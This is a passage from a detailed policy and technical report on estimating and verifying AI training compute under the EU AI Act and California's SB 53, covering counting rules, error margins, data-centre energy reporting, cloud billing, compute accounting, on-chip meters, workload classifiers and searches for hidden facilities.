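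It can also be unclear who made the change. A customer may fine-tune a model through an online service while the original developer keeps the parameters on its own servers. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control of the parameters may be an important factor.

Under SB 53, whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computation it has itself used or intends to use. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's 10^26 model therefore does not appear to become one. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer, so that two firms could not deliberately split the training of a model and report separate totals.

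### How much error the Commission allows

A developer may use any method, provided it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. Llama's two counts would satisfy this test, since 4.4×10^25 is within 30% of 3.8×10^25. SB 53 does not set a margin of error.

The 30% describes how accurate the estimate has to be and does not raise the threshold to 1.3×10^25. For the invented company, an estimate of 9.7×10^24 means the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8×10^24 to 1.26×10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 leaves similar doubt about whether the model is above the threshold. The requirement to report two significant figures may make the estimate look more precise than it is.

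The EPA demands much greater accuracy from power plants. A chimney monitor that differed from the agency's reference method by 30% would fail its accuracy audit. The wide margin for compute estimates is reasonable while most models are far from the threshold, but it makes a borderline case hard to prove against a developer that has kept a plausible record of its assumptions.

The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the guidelines do show how the Commission intends to enforce it. The Commission's own page dates them to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models but describes no change to the counting rules, so the later dates may be mistakes rather than signs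 of a revision. The 10^25 threshold has attracted more criticism than the counting method. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had called for an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one.

### When to count and what to record

The estimate the Commission expects before pre-training is only a forecast. Erben and colleagues proposed that developers should give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. SB 53 also counts planned computation, so a company that has started training can qualify based on the amount it intends to use.

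A developer whose forecast is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its actual and expected computation, because plans can change during training. If the invented company extends pre-training by 20% because its model is still improving, its total under the Commission's rules rises from 9.7×10^24 to about 1.1×10^25. The Commission may also require notice before training ends if the developer can reasonably foresee that it is likely to cross the threshold. With a forecast of 9.7×10^24, giving early notice would be safer, because the company risks only some unnecessary paperwork, while it may miss a legal deadline if it crosses the threshold without noticing.

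Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report, similar to a company's financial accounts, that an auditor can check. A developer near the threshold would need to keep at least these records:

- the number and type of chips it used in each period, how long they ran, and which job they were doing;
- the measured utilisation, the peak rate and number format behind it, and whether it includes repeated calculations;
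- the total and active parameters, and the number of tokens processed, counting repeats;
- the computation used for each later round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning;
- all the private synthetic data it generated, including what it discarded;
- the origin of any parameters it took from another model, with that model's training compute if known;
- the work it left out of the total, how large it was, and the reason for excluding it;
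- each forecast and revision, with its date.

The dates matter because the EU's two-week deadline can start when a developer learns that it will cross the threshold. Without them, a company that reports late could claim that it had only just found out.

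## Why computation is harder to meter than installed capacity

A regulator needs the developer's own estimate of training compute because it can't read the figure from a meter, the way a grid operator can read a power plant's output. Electricity leaves a plant through a few cables, and a megawatt-hour counts the same whatever the customer does with it. The operations in a data centre, however, stay inside the building, and only those that train a particular model count towards a compute threshold.

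| Property | Power plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | Megawatts on a nameplate, which a test at full output can confirm | Number of chips times their peak rate, which depends on the number format |
| Best rate in practice | Close to the nameplate | Often about 40% of the peak in large training runs |
| Output | Electricity, which crosses a metered boundary | Operations, which stay inside |
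| Record kept by someone else | The buyer's or grid operator's | The cloud company's if the developer rents; none if it owns the chips |
| Does the purpose matter? | No | Yes, because only training counts |
| What the total belongs to | One plant in one year | One model, possibly trained at several sites over many months |

### Capacity and peak rates

An official can confirm a gas turbine's capacity by having the operator run it at full output and reading the meter. For a data centre, the official can count the chips and look up their peak rate. The operator could also run a standard benchmark on the whole cluster, as supercomputer centres do, though this would interrupt other work.

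Unlike a power rating in megawatts, a measure of computation depends on the number format. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has a peak of about 9.9×10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so it would fall just below Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit and well above it in 8-bit.

Developers also never reach the chips' peak rate in training. Unlike a power plant at 40% utilisation, which has more than half its capacity to spare, a training cluster at 40% may have every chip assigned to the run and drawing close to full power, because the chips lose so much time waiting for data. An electricity meter therefore can't show how many operations the chips performed, even if the official knows exactly which chips they are.

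Data centres also change faster than power plants. A turbine may run for decades, while a data centre operator can replace the chips after a few years without changing the building's power supply. Nvidia's H100 has about 3.2 times the peak rate of its predecessor, the A100, and draws up to 700 watts instead of 400, so it provides about 1.8 times as much computation per watt. An official who knows only a site's megawatts therefore can't reliably estimate its FLOP/s.

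### Several jobs in one building, one job in several buildings

A company can use the same chips to train a model overnight, answer customers' questions the next day and run a weather simulation after that. Ansari points out that companies that allocate clusters for training also serve users' requests. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving users, because much of it also consists of a model writing answers.

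Electricity use gives some evidence of a large training run, which draws heavy power for weeks. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that power readings alone can't distinguish training from other demanding work, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. It found no published study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

A single run can also use more than one site. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres. If a developer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among four sites, each would perform 2.5×10^25, and an official inspecting one site would have no reason to suspect the total. Executive Order 14110 dealt with part of this problem by defining a cluster partly by whether its chips could exchange data at more than 100 gigabits a second. That makes sense for chips in one building, but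 a developer can design training to need less communication between distant sites.

Training compute is also harder to meter because it is counted per model, not per year. A plant's owner can close the accounts at the end of the year and start again from zero, but a model's total may include work from two calendar years with a pause of several months in between.

### The role of a buyer

Electricity meters are reliable partly because the generator gains money from a high reading and the buyer saves money from a low one. Each can keep its own record and dispute the other's, so a regulator benefits from a check that both sides would want anyway.

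Rented computation also has a seller that wants payment for every chip-hour and a buyer that doesn't want to pay for chips it didn't use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that cloud companies already record the type of chips, the hours used and how the chips were connected, to bill customers and detect fraud.

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days and is billed for 21.6 million chip-hours. Even at their peak 16-bit rate, the chips could have performed no more than 7.7×10^25 FLOP, so the developer could not have reached 10^26 in that format on this contract. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the chips would have performed about 3.1×10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. An official can't tell from the bill whether all of that went into one model, but would have good grounds to ask.

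The opposing interests of buyer and seller are a weaker check on records of computation than on records of electricity. A developer can rent from three cloud companies, each of which sees only its own share. The two sides' interests may also be less opposed than they seem. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power to OpenAI and holds a large stake in it. The bill records chip-hours, over which the parties do have opposite interests, but neither has a commercial reason to record how many operations went into training.

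When a developer owns its data centre, no outside supplier bills it for the computation it uses. The developer may have detailed logs, because its research teams compete for chips, but it controls those logs and benefits from a low count. Energy regulators face much the same problem with a factory that runs on its own generator, since the power never passes through a buyer's meter.

The chip manufacturer has records of how many chips it delivered to the developer, and the electricity supplier has records of how much power the site used (unless the site generates its own). An auditor can use these records to calculate an upper limit on the site's computation, much as auditors of biofuel plants compare reported production with purchases of raw materials. That comparison works for biofuel because the raw materials are turned into fuel, but an auditor can learn less from a data centre's records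 because the site can use the same electricity for training, for serving customers or for work unrelated to AI.

### What capacity reveals about use

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

With 100,000 chips, this takes 29 days. The table shows four ways an operator might use such a cluster over a year.

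| Use over the year | Largest total for one model (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| All chips serve customers | 0 | No |
| All chips train 13 separate models in turn, four weeks each | 9.7×10^25 | No |
| All chips train one model for 29 days, then serve customers | 1.0×10^26 | Yes, just |
| 10,000 chips train one model all year, and the rest serve customers | 1.3×10^26 | Yes |

Installed capacity is the same in all four cases, and the electricity bills could be similar. The operator that does the most training, with more than 10^27 operations in total, stays below the threshold on every model. The operator that exceeds the threshold by the widest margin uses only a tenth of its chips for training.

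The largest data centres make the problem worse because they can do the computation for a large training run within days. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. As a rough estimate, if the site held only H100s, each needing 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, it could power about 630,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 4.6 days and the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 11 hours.

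Colossus 2 actually has newer chips that do more work per watt than H100s. If they do 1.7 times as much, the larger run would take a little under three days. But keeping hundreds of thousands of chips busy on one run is difficult, and at 20% utilisation the H100s would need about nine days. The estimate could be off by a factor of two or so, but on any of these assumptions the site could complete anywhere from zero to dozens of such runs in a year.

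Capacity is more useful for ruling sites out. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses roughly 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A site with H100s that used 20 gigawatt-hours in the whole year can't have done the run alone.

### The EU's reporting rule for data centres

The EU already has a duty tied to the installed capacity of computing equipment, though its purpose is to save energy and water. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due by 15 May each year.

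Installed IT power means the combined rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment. If the operator can't work that out, it may report the largest load the building's power and cooling systems can support. The two figures can differ greatly in a half-empty building, so the operator must state which one it used. It must also report the electricity that entered the site and the part that went to IT equipment, and keep a record of its measuring devices for ten years.

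The 500-kilowatt trigger is low enough for AI purposes. If each H100 needs 1.3 kilowatts before cooling, a site of that size could run about 385 of them, and they would take two years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer could still combine several sites that are each below the trigger.

#### How many operators reported

In the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), consultants from EY and two research institutes examined the first round of reporting. They had data from 770 data centres, about 35% of an estimated 2,199. Six countries supplied no usable data. Reports came from 73% of the estimated total in Germany, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden.

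The true response rate may be higher or lower than 35%. The estimate of 2,199 came partly from a website where operators list themselves voluntarily, and nobody knew how many of those sites were large enough to have to report. Of the 770 that reported, 608 were above 500 kilowatts. No national government could supply a full count of the data centres on its territory, so officials had no complete list to check for missing reports. By contrast, American officials enforcing the Acid Rain Program know which power plants it covers.

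Some of the causes were ordinary problems with a new system, such as late submissions and failed uploads. Others will be harder to remove. More than half the reporting sites were colocation centres, where customers install their own equipment in someone else's building. The EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's European association, says colocation operators do not own or have access to their customers' IT equipment. The rule gave them some exemptions and let them collect figures from customers anonymously.

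#### How good the data were

Nearly all the operators that reported gave a figure for total electricity use. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the institutes behind the study, said that some sites had reported more electricity for their IT equipment than for the whole building, which is impossible (Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*). About 99% of the reports passed a check for this error.

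The weakest data concerned how heavily operators used their capacity. The consultants divided each site's electricity use by its installed power to get its full-load hours, the time it would have taken to use that much electricity at full power. Only 68.7% of the results were plausible. Many of the rest were below 50 hours, and others were above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. The consultants considered 76.8% of data centres reliable overall, but that test was apparently looser, because it flagged 151 sites and the check on full-load hours alone flagged 183.

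The published averages suggest that some operators made large mistakes in reporting installed power. Average installed power was 17,075 kilowatts and average electricity use was about 19.8 million kilowatt-hours, which implies only 1,160 hours a year at full power. The medians, 1,287 kilowatts and 8.0 million kilowatt-hours, imply about 6,200 hours. A few operators may have entered watts instead of kilowatts. The consultants' first check on installed power would have missed most such errors, because a site passed if its kilowatts were lower than its kilowatt-hours for the year, which requires only slightly more than one hour's use at full power.

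These faults show how little an authority learns from a capacity figure that nobody checks, even when the quantity is simple and the operator has no strong reason to lie. They don't show that installed capacity is hard to measure, since an inspector could have corrected many of them by visiting the site or reading the equipment's labels.

#### What the reports reveal about AI

The electricity that the average reporting site used in a year would have been enough for H100s to perform about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold. Most of these sites presumably ran ordinary servers. The reports aren't enough to confirm this, because operators don't have to state how many operations their equipment performed or whether any of it trained a model.

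They do have to report the computing capacity of their servers, based on a standard efficiency test. But the consultants concluded that this indicator was probably too vague and could not measure the performance of servers built around graphics processors, the chips most developers use for AI.

The reports also come too late. Operators report totals for a calendar year by the following May, so a run completed in January 2026 would appear only as part of a total due in May 2027, long after the AI Act's two-week deadline for notification. National governments and the Commission can see each site's report but must keep it confidential, so rivals and researchers can't check it for errors as they can with American power plants' emissions data.

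The Commission has since tried to improve the data. In March 2026, the European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) tightened the timetable and dropped figures on data traffic, which some operators had struggled to provide. In September, the Commission proposed public labels that grade each site's energy and water efficiency, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that a proposal for minimum standards is planned for the second quarter of 2027. These changes should make the database more useful for its intended purpose, but it still would not record training.

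### Where computation is easy to measure

Many supporters of compute thresholds think computation is unusually easy to regulate. Heim and Koessler, whose case for thresholds relies partly on checks by cloud companies, describe training compute as simple and cheap to calculate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises the wider argument that computation is detectable and quantifiable, and that governments can restrict access to it by controlling chip sales.

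Large training sites are hard to conceal. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. A run on 100,000 H100s would draw about a thousand times as much. An electricity supplier would almost certainly notice a customer of that size, and the site would also give off a great deal of heat.

A capacity register could produce a short list of places to look for large training runs. To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s and 48 megawatts. Only 55 of the 770 sites in the EU's first reporting round reported more than 10 megawatts of IT power. The list gets longer as the threshold falls. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time needs only about 5 megawatts, and another 217 sites reported between 2 and 10 megawatts.

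Computation is also easier to quantify than the alternatives. A developer can calculate its training compute in an afternoon from records it already has, whereas nobody can calculate how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method of measurement, but they think the details matter little because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30% equals two to three months of growth. This is a good answer if the authority only wants to know which developers are near the frontier, but it doesn't help with a company whose total is close to a threshold.

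Outsiders can verify a training run most easily when the developer rents all its chips from one company, and much less easily when the developer owns them. When the developer owns the chips, an authority can establish from chip deliveries and electricity bills roughly how large a run was possible. To find out whether such a run took place, it also needs evidence of what the chips were doing.

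## How to check a declared run and find an undeclared one

When a developer declares a training run, the authority can check a specific claim about which model was trained, on which chips, for how long and with how much total computation, but it has no such claim to start from when a run is undeclared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate problems and point out that a developer intent on breaking a rule will choose the route the authority watches least well. Strong checks on declared runs therefore achieve little if undeclared ones are easy to hide.

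### Checks on a declared run

The table runs from the least demanding check to the most demanding. The last column gives Ansari's April 2026 ratings, from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, of how close each mechanism was to use. "Available" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Needs research" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so they may not reflect progress inside chip companies or intelligence agencies.

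| Check | What it can prove | What the authority needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and billing records | The most computation the developer could have used | Invoices from sellers and cloud companies | Available |
| Power records | Whether the declared run is physically plausible | Electricity bills or meter readings | Available for rough checks |
| Training logs and checkpoints | Whether the developer's account is consistent | Internal files, including copies of the model | Not rated separately |
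| Compute accounting | Whether a large run could be missing from the list | Records of every job in the data centre | Not rated separately |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared training took place | Checkpoints, data, code and chips to run them on | Needs research |
| Secure counters on the chip | How many operations each chip performed | Redesigned chips | Needs research |
| Guarantee processors | What each chip did and did not do | Sealed hardware around each chip | Needs research |

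### Purchase, billing and power records

An authority can start with cloud companies' bills, which show the most training each customer could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes using these bills to help estimate each customer's training compute. The cloud company would calculate the compute for each job by the hardware method, add up the results and check the hours against its bills. Twice a year, it would report the totals to the US export control agency or an accredited auditor.

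If the company can't measure utilisation, it would assume a default, which can determine whether a customer appears to exceed the EU's threshold. Suppose a customer pays for 5 million H100 chip-hours in six months. That is 7.2×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, below the threshold, but 1.8×10^25 at the full 16-bit rate, well above it. An authority that uses the reports to decide whom to question should choose a high default, because a low one would leave out customers it ought to ask about.

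No regulator runs these audits yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate them moderately effective. A customer could split its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share figures, as banks do to detect fraud.

Electricity records provide a cruder check. By the earlier estimate for H100s, a declared run of 3×10^25 FLOP should have used about 30 gigawatt-hours, so a site that used only 10 all year can't have done it as described.

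### Training logs and checkpoints

Training software normally logs the loss, the number of tokens processed and any interruptions at each step, and it also saves checkpoints. An auditor can use these records to estimate the compute used, C ≈ 6 × P × D, by counting the parameters in a checkpoint to get P and multiplying the number of steps by the tokens in each step to get D. The auditor can then compare the estimate with the bill for chip-hours, which would usually reveal an honest mistake.

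The developer controls all these files and could rewrite them before the auditor arrives. To make any rewriting detectable, the developer can record a hash of each file as soon as the software saves it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and altering the file changes the code. The authority could store the hashes without seeing the model, then ask for the files later and check that they match the hashes.

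*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform to which developers submit their model, data and settings. The platform runs the training and automatically signs a record containing the file hashes. Anyone with the record can confirm that the files are the ones the platform handled. But the record only covers jobs run on the platform, so a developer could train one model there and another elsewhere without a record.

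### Compute accounting

Compute accounting addresses that gap by starting from the data centre instead of the model. The operator lists everything its chips did over a period and shows that the list accounts for nearly all their chip-hours. The remaining hours must be too few for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that operators keep a registry of workloads for this purpose.

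Suppose a data centre has 50,000 H100s. Over a 90-day quarter they provide 50,000 × 90 × 24 = 108 million chip-hours, and the operator accounts for them as follows.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 52 | Request logs and customers' bills |
| One declared training run | 24 | Training log and hashed checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning and small experiments | 14 | Records from the software that assigns jobs to chips |
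| Idle or under repair | 6 | Power readings and maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 12 | None |
| Total | 108 | |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours could hold:

(12×10^6 × 3,600) × (4×10^14) ≈ 1.7×10^25 FLOP

That is too little for a run of 10^26. Even if the chips had worked at their full 16-bit rate, the total would be only 4.3×10^25. So the operator has shown that these hours did not contain a run above California's threshold, but it has not ruled out one above the EU's. To do that, it would have to bring the unexplained hours below about 7 million assuming 40% utilisation, or below 2.8 million (2.6% of total hours) assuming full speed.

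A run can also last longer than a quarter or use several data centres. Six quarters like this one, or six similar data centres in a single quarter, would leave enough unexplained hours for a run of 10^26. The authority therefore has to add up the unexplained hours over time and across a company's sites. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for example by setting the limit for each part of the check at half the overall threshold.

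An operator could also overstate the chip-hours used by a run it declares. If the run took 20 million chip-hours and the operator recorded 24 million, the unexplained remainder would shrink by another 4 million. The authority therefore needs its own estimate of how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems because it requires predicting the best utilisation a given job could achieve on a given cluster and the power it would draw.

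A domestic regulator could ask for accounts like these now, since large operators already keep bills and job records. The accounts would be about as trustworthy as a company's unaudited financial statements.

### Re-running samples of the training

An auditor who doubts the declared run can repeat parts of it. Somebody who starts from the same parameters and uses the same data and settings should get almost the same result. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out one procedure:

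1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one it records the starting parameters, the data used and the final parameters.
2. It publishes a hash covering these records, so it can't change them later.
3. A random draw then selects the segments to check, using a number that did not exist when the developer published the hash.
4. The verifier repeats those segments and measures how far its result is from the recorded one, compared with how far the parameters moved during the segment.

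If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that k random draws miss every false one is about (1 − f)^k. With 5% of segments false, 60 draws would miss them all less than 5% of the time. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B split into 10,000 segments, repeating 60 of them would take 0.6% of the original computation, or about a week on 1,000 H100s. But a sample that small would usually miss isolated problems. If only ten of the 10,000 segments were false, the auditor would find at least one about 6% of the time.

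A developer near a compute threshold is more likely to leave training out of its declaration than to invent it. Repeating the declared segments won't reveal an omission, but the auditor can look for one by comparing the hashes for the whole run, without repeating any training. Each segment should start with exactly the parameters that the previous one ended with, and the first should start from random numbers or a model of known origin, so a missing stretch would leave a break in the chain.

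Repeated training rarely matches the original exactly, because large clusters can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact replay is difficult in training optimised for speed, and that making it reproducible can raise costs or change the training itself. The verifier therefore has to accept a close match, which makes some forgeries possible. Cryptographic proofs that the computation was done correctly would remove this uncertainty, but they are still too expensive for routine use on large models.

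Re-running also requires access to the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. A domestic inspector could visit the developer's premises and watch it repeat the segments. Governments that distrust each other would need a neutral data centre whose security both could check, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Ansari rates the method as needing research because nobody has proved the existing schemes secure or built one that works at the scale of the largest runs.

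### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations and records its memory use and power draw. These counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) may be able to alter the readings. Ansari thinks they could still help a domestic regulator in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how to detect signs that a chip is in use without relying on the chip's own reports, by measuring how its timing and memory respond to test computations. This could show that a chip is busy, but it falls far short of a certified count of operations.

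A secure meter would need new circuits. One design places thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works and needs authorised renewal. The designer estimates that 10,000 of these blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks so small could also include enough protection against physical attack, and nobody has built one.

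Leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, according to the best available estimate, which Ansari takes from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues. Wide deployment would take about another 4 years, because data centres replace their chips gradually. If serious work began at the end of 2026, meters would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a developer could train on older chips that have no meters.

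A perfect counter would replace the estimate of utilisation with a measured total for each chip, but somebody would still need compute accounting to divide that total among the models the chip had worked on.

### Guarantee processors

A guarantee processor is meant to record how much computation an AI chip performs and what the computation is for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes placing this processor beside the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors the data and instructions that pass between the chip and the outside world. It issues a signed receipt for each workload, and the receipt can confirm facts such as the amount of computation without revealing the model.

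An operator could combine the receipts to prove that none of its workloads belonged to a run above the threshold, and that those workloads add up to the data centre's full capacity. The guarantee processor could also confirm that a chip was idle. In the example above, the operator would then have a receipt for each of the 108 million chip-hours, and the authority would not need to rely on the operator's job records.

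If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could disable itself permanently. According to Ansari, the designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has yet published how much the extra processor would slow down the chip it monitors.

### Hidden use of a known data centre

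An operator might tell the authority that its chips are answering customers' requests while some of them are training a model. Compute accounting limits how much training the operator could hide if the declared workloads are real. To check whether they are real, researchers have tried to identify what a chip is doing from outside signals, a technique called workload classification.

A classifier learns to recognise training from patterns in power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari cites one that was 95% accurate across ten types of model, but the data came from a cooperative setting. As of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested how often classifiers fail when an operator disguises its work.

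Even a classifier with 95% accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 harmless jobs. The flags would be useful for deciding where to look but a poor basis for a penalty.

Several studies have since begun to test classifiers against deception. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already make available to software and includes operators who try to mislead the classifier. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) argues that no improvement to a classifier will help if the operator can falsify those readings and accepts some loss of speed, so it uses a current probe, owned by the verifier and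 attached to the chip's power supply. The study collected 1,610 recordings with the probe, 680 of them from deliberate attempts to deceive.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the clearest error rates. Kimpson used a coil around the supply cable to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a chip. The monitor learns the pattern of current that declared work produces and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training mixed in with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work alone.

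These are good results for one chip, but a data centre has thousands. At the same rate, probes on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm. An authority could ignore alarms that were brief or affected only a few chips, but somebody would have to test such a rule at full scale before using it.

The monitor also depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording.

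One power meter for the whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the meter reading as a fixed overhead plus the power drawn by AI work. The verifier then judges whether the reading better fits the data centre doing its declared work or replacing some of its work for customers with training. In the model, a training run repeats its cycle of computation roughly 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, so the verifier can look for that rhythm in the total power reading.

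A different approach is to monitor the data centre's connections. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier records a hash and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves. If the verifier later questions a workload, the operator has to show that the declared work would have produced exactly that traffic. This checks the operator's account of a known data centre, but it can't reveal a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

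### Checks on cloud customers

An honest cloud company may have a dishonest customer. Several proposals would require cloud companies to confirm a large customer's identity, owners and stated purpose before renting it chips, much as banks have to establish who their customers are and where their money comes from. Executive Order 14110 included a requirement of this kind for foreign customers.

Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. This suits a training rule well because the company doesn't need to see the customer's data or code. It would also give the authority notice before the customer crossed the threshold.

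A cloud company can also check whether a customer's stated purpose fits its business. If a small biology laboratory rented thousands of chips, for example, the company would have reason to ask why. Avellar and Grunewald give this check their lowest rating for effectiveness, because a determined customer could set up or buy a company with a plausible business. They think broader ownership checks work better, but mainly before a sale.

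As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Commerce Department power to do so where national security or foreign policy is at risk. None of these checks would cover a developer that owns its chips.

### Finding a hidden facility

Inspecting declared sites can give an authority false confidence. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's nuclear facilities but did not detect its secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's focus on checking individual facilities. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country.

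A search for undeclared AI training runs can start with chip manufacturers' sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, would require owners of large chip clusters to declare them. National authorities would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from companies that make and distribute chips and servers. If a company bought 20,000 chips and declared 12,000, it would have to account for the other 8,000.

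*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, uses Epoch AI's counts to show how much public information reveals about where AI chips are and who owns them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had located the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. It included only large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a government with access to private records should be able to locate many more.

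Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to about a million, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s at 40% utilisation could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days, although the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners.

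#### Satellites and power records

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site drawing 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on such a small building. At 1 megawatt, the equipment resembles that of hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 chips can fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

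Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, based on a single test of an image classifier. The classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites between about 3 and 10 megawatts. The test also didn't include any sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner who tried could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

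Satellites are much better suited to enforcing California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP than the EU's threshold of 10^25, which a developer can reach with fewer chips or in less time. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach California's threshold, but only 29 days to reach the EU's. Even 1,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold in nine and a half months.

Electricity suppliers can identify customers that use a steady 10 megawatts day and night, but many of these are not data centres. They include factories, large hospitals and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Somebody would have to visit the unexplained sites or question their operators. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption.

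#### Registries, location checks and inspections

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. This is practical because few companies make these chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of them, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. Ansari thinks a registry could be built soon, with engineering work but no new research. It would be much less complete for chips already sold.

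An authority would also have to check that the chips are at the locations listed in the registry. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia is developing software that works this way. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that an owner may be able to distort the timing, and that the method works only once a chip is installed and connected.

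The authority could instead pick a few serial numbers at random and require the owner to send in those chips within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption.

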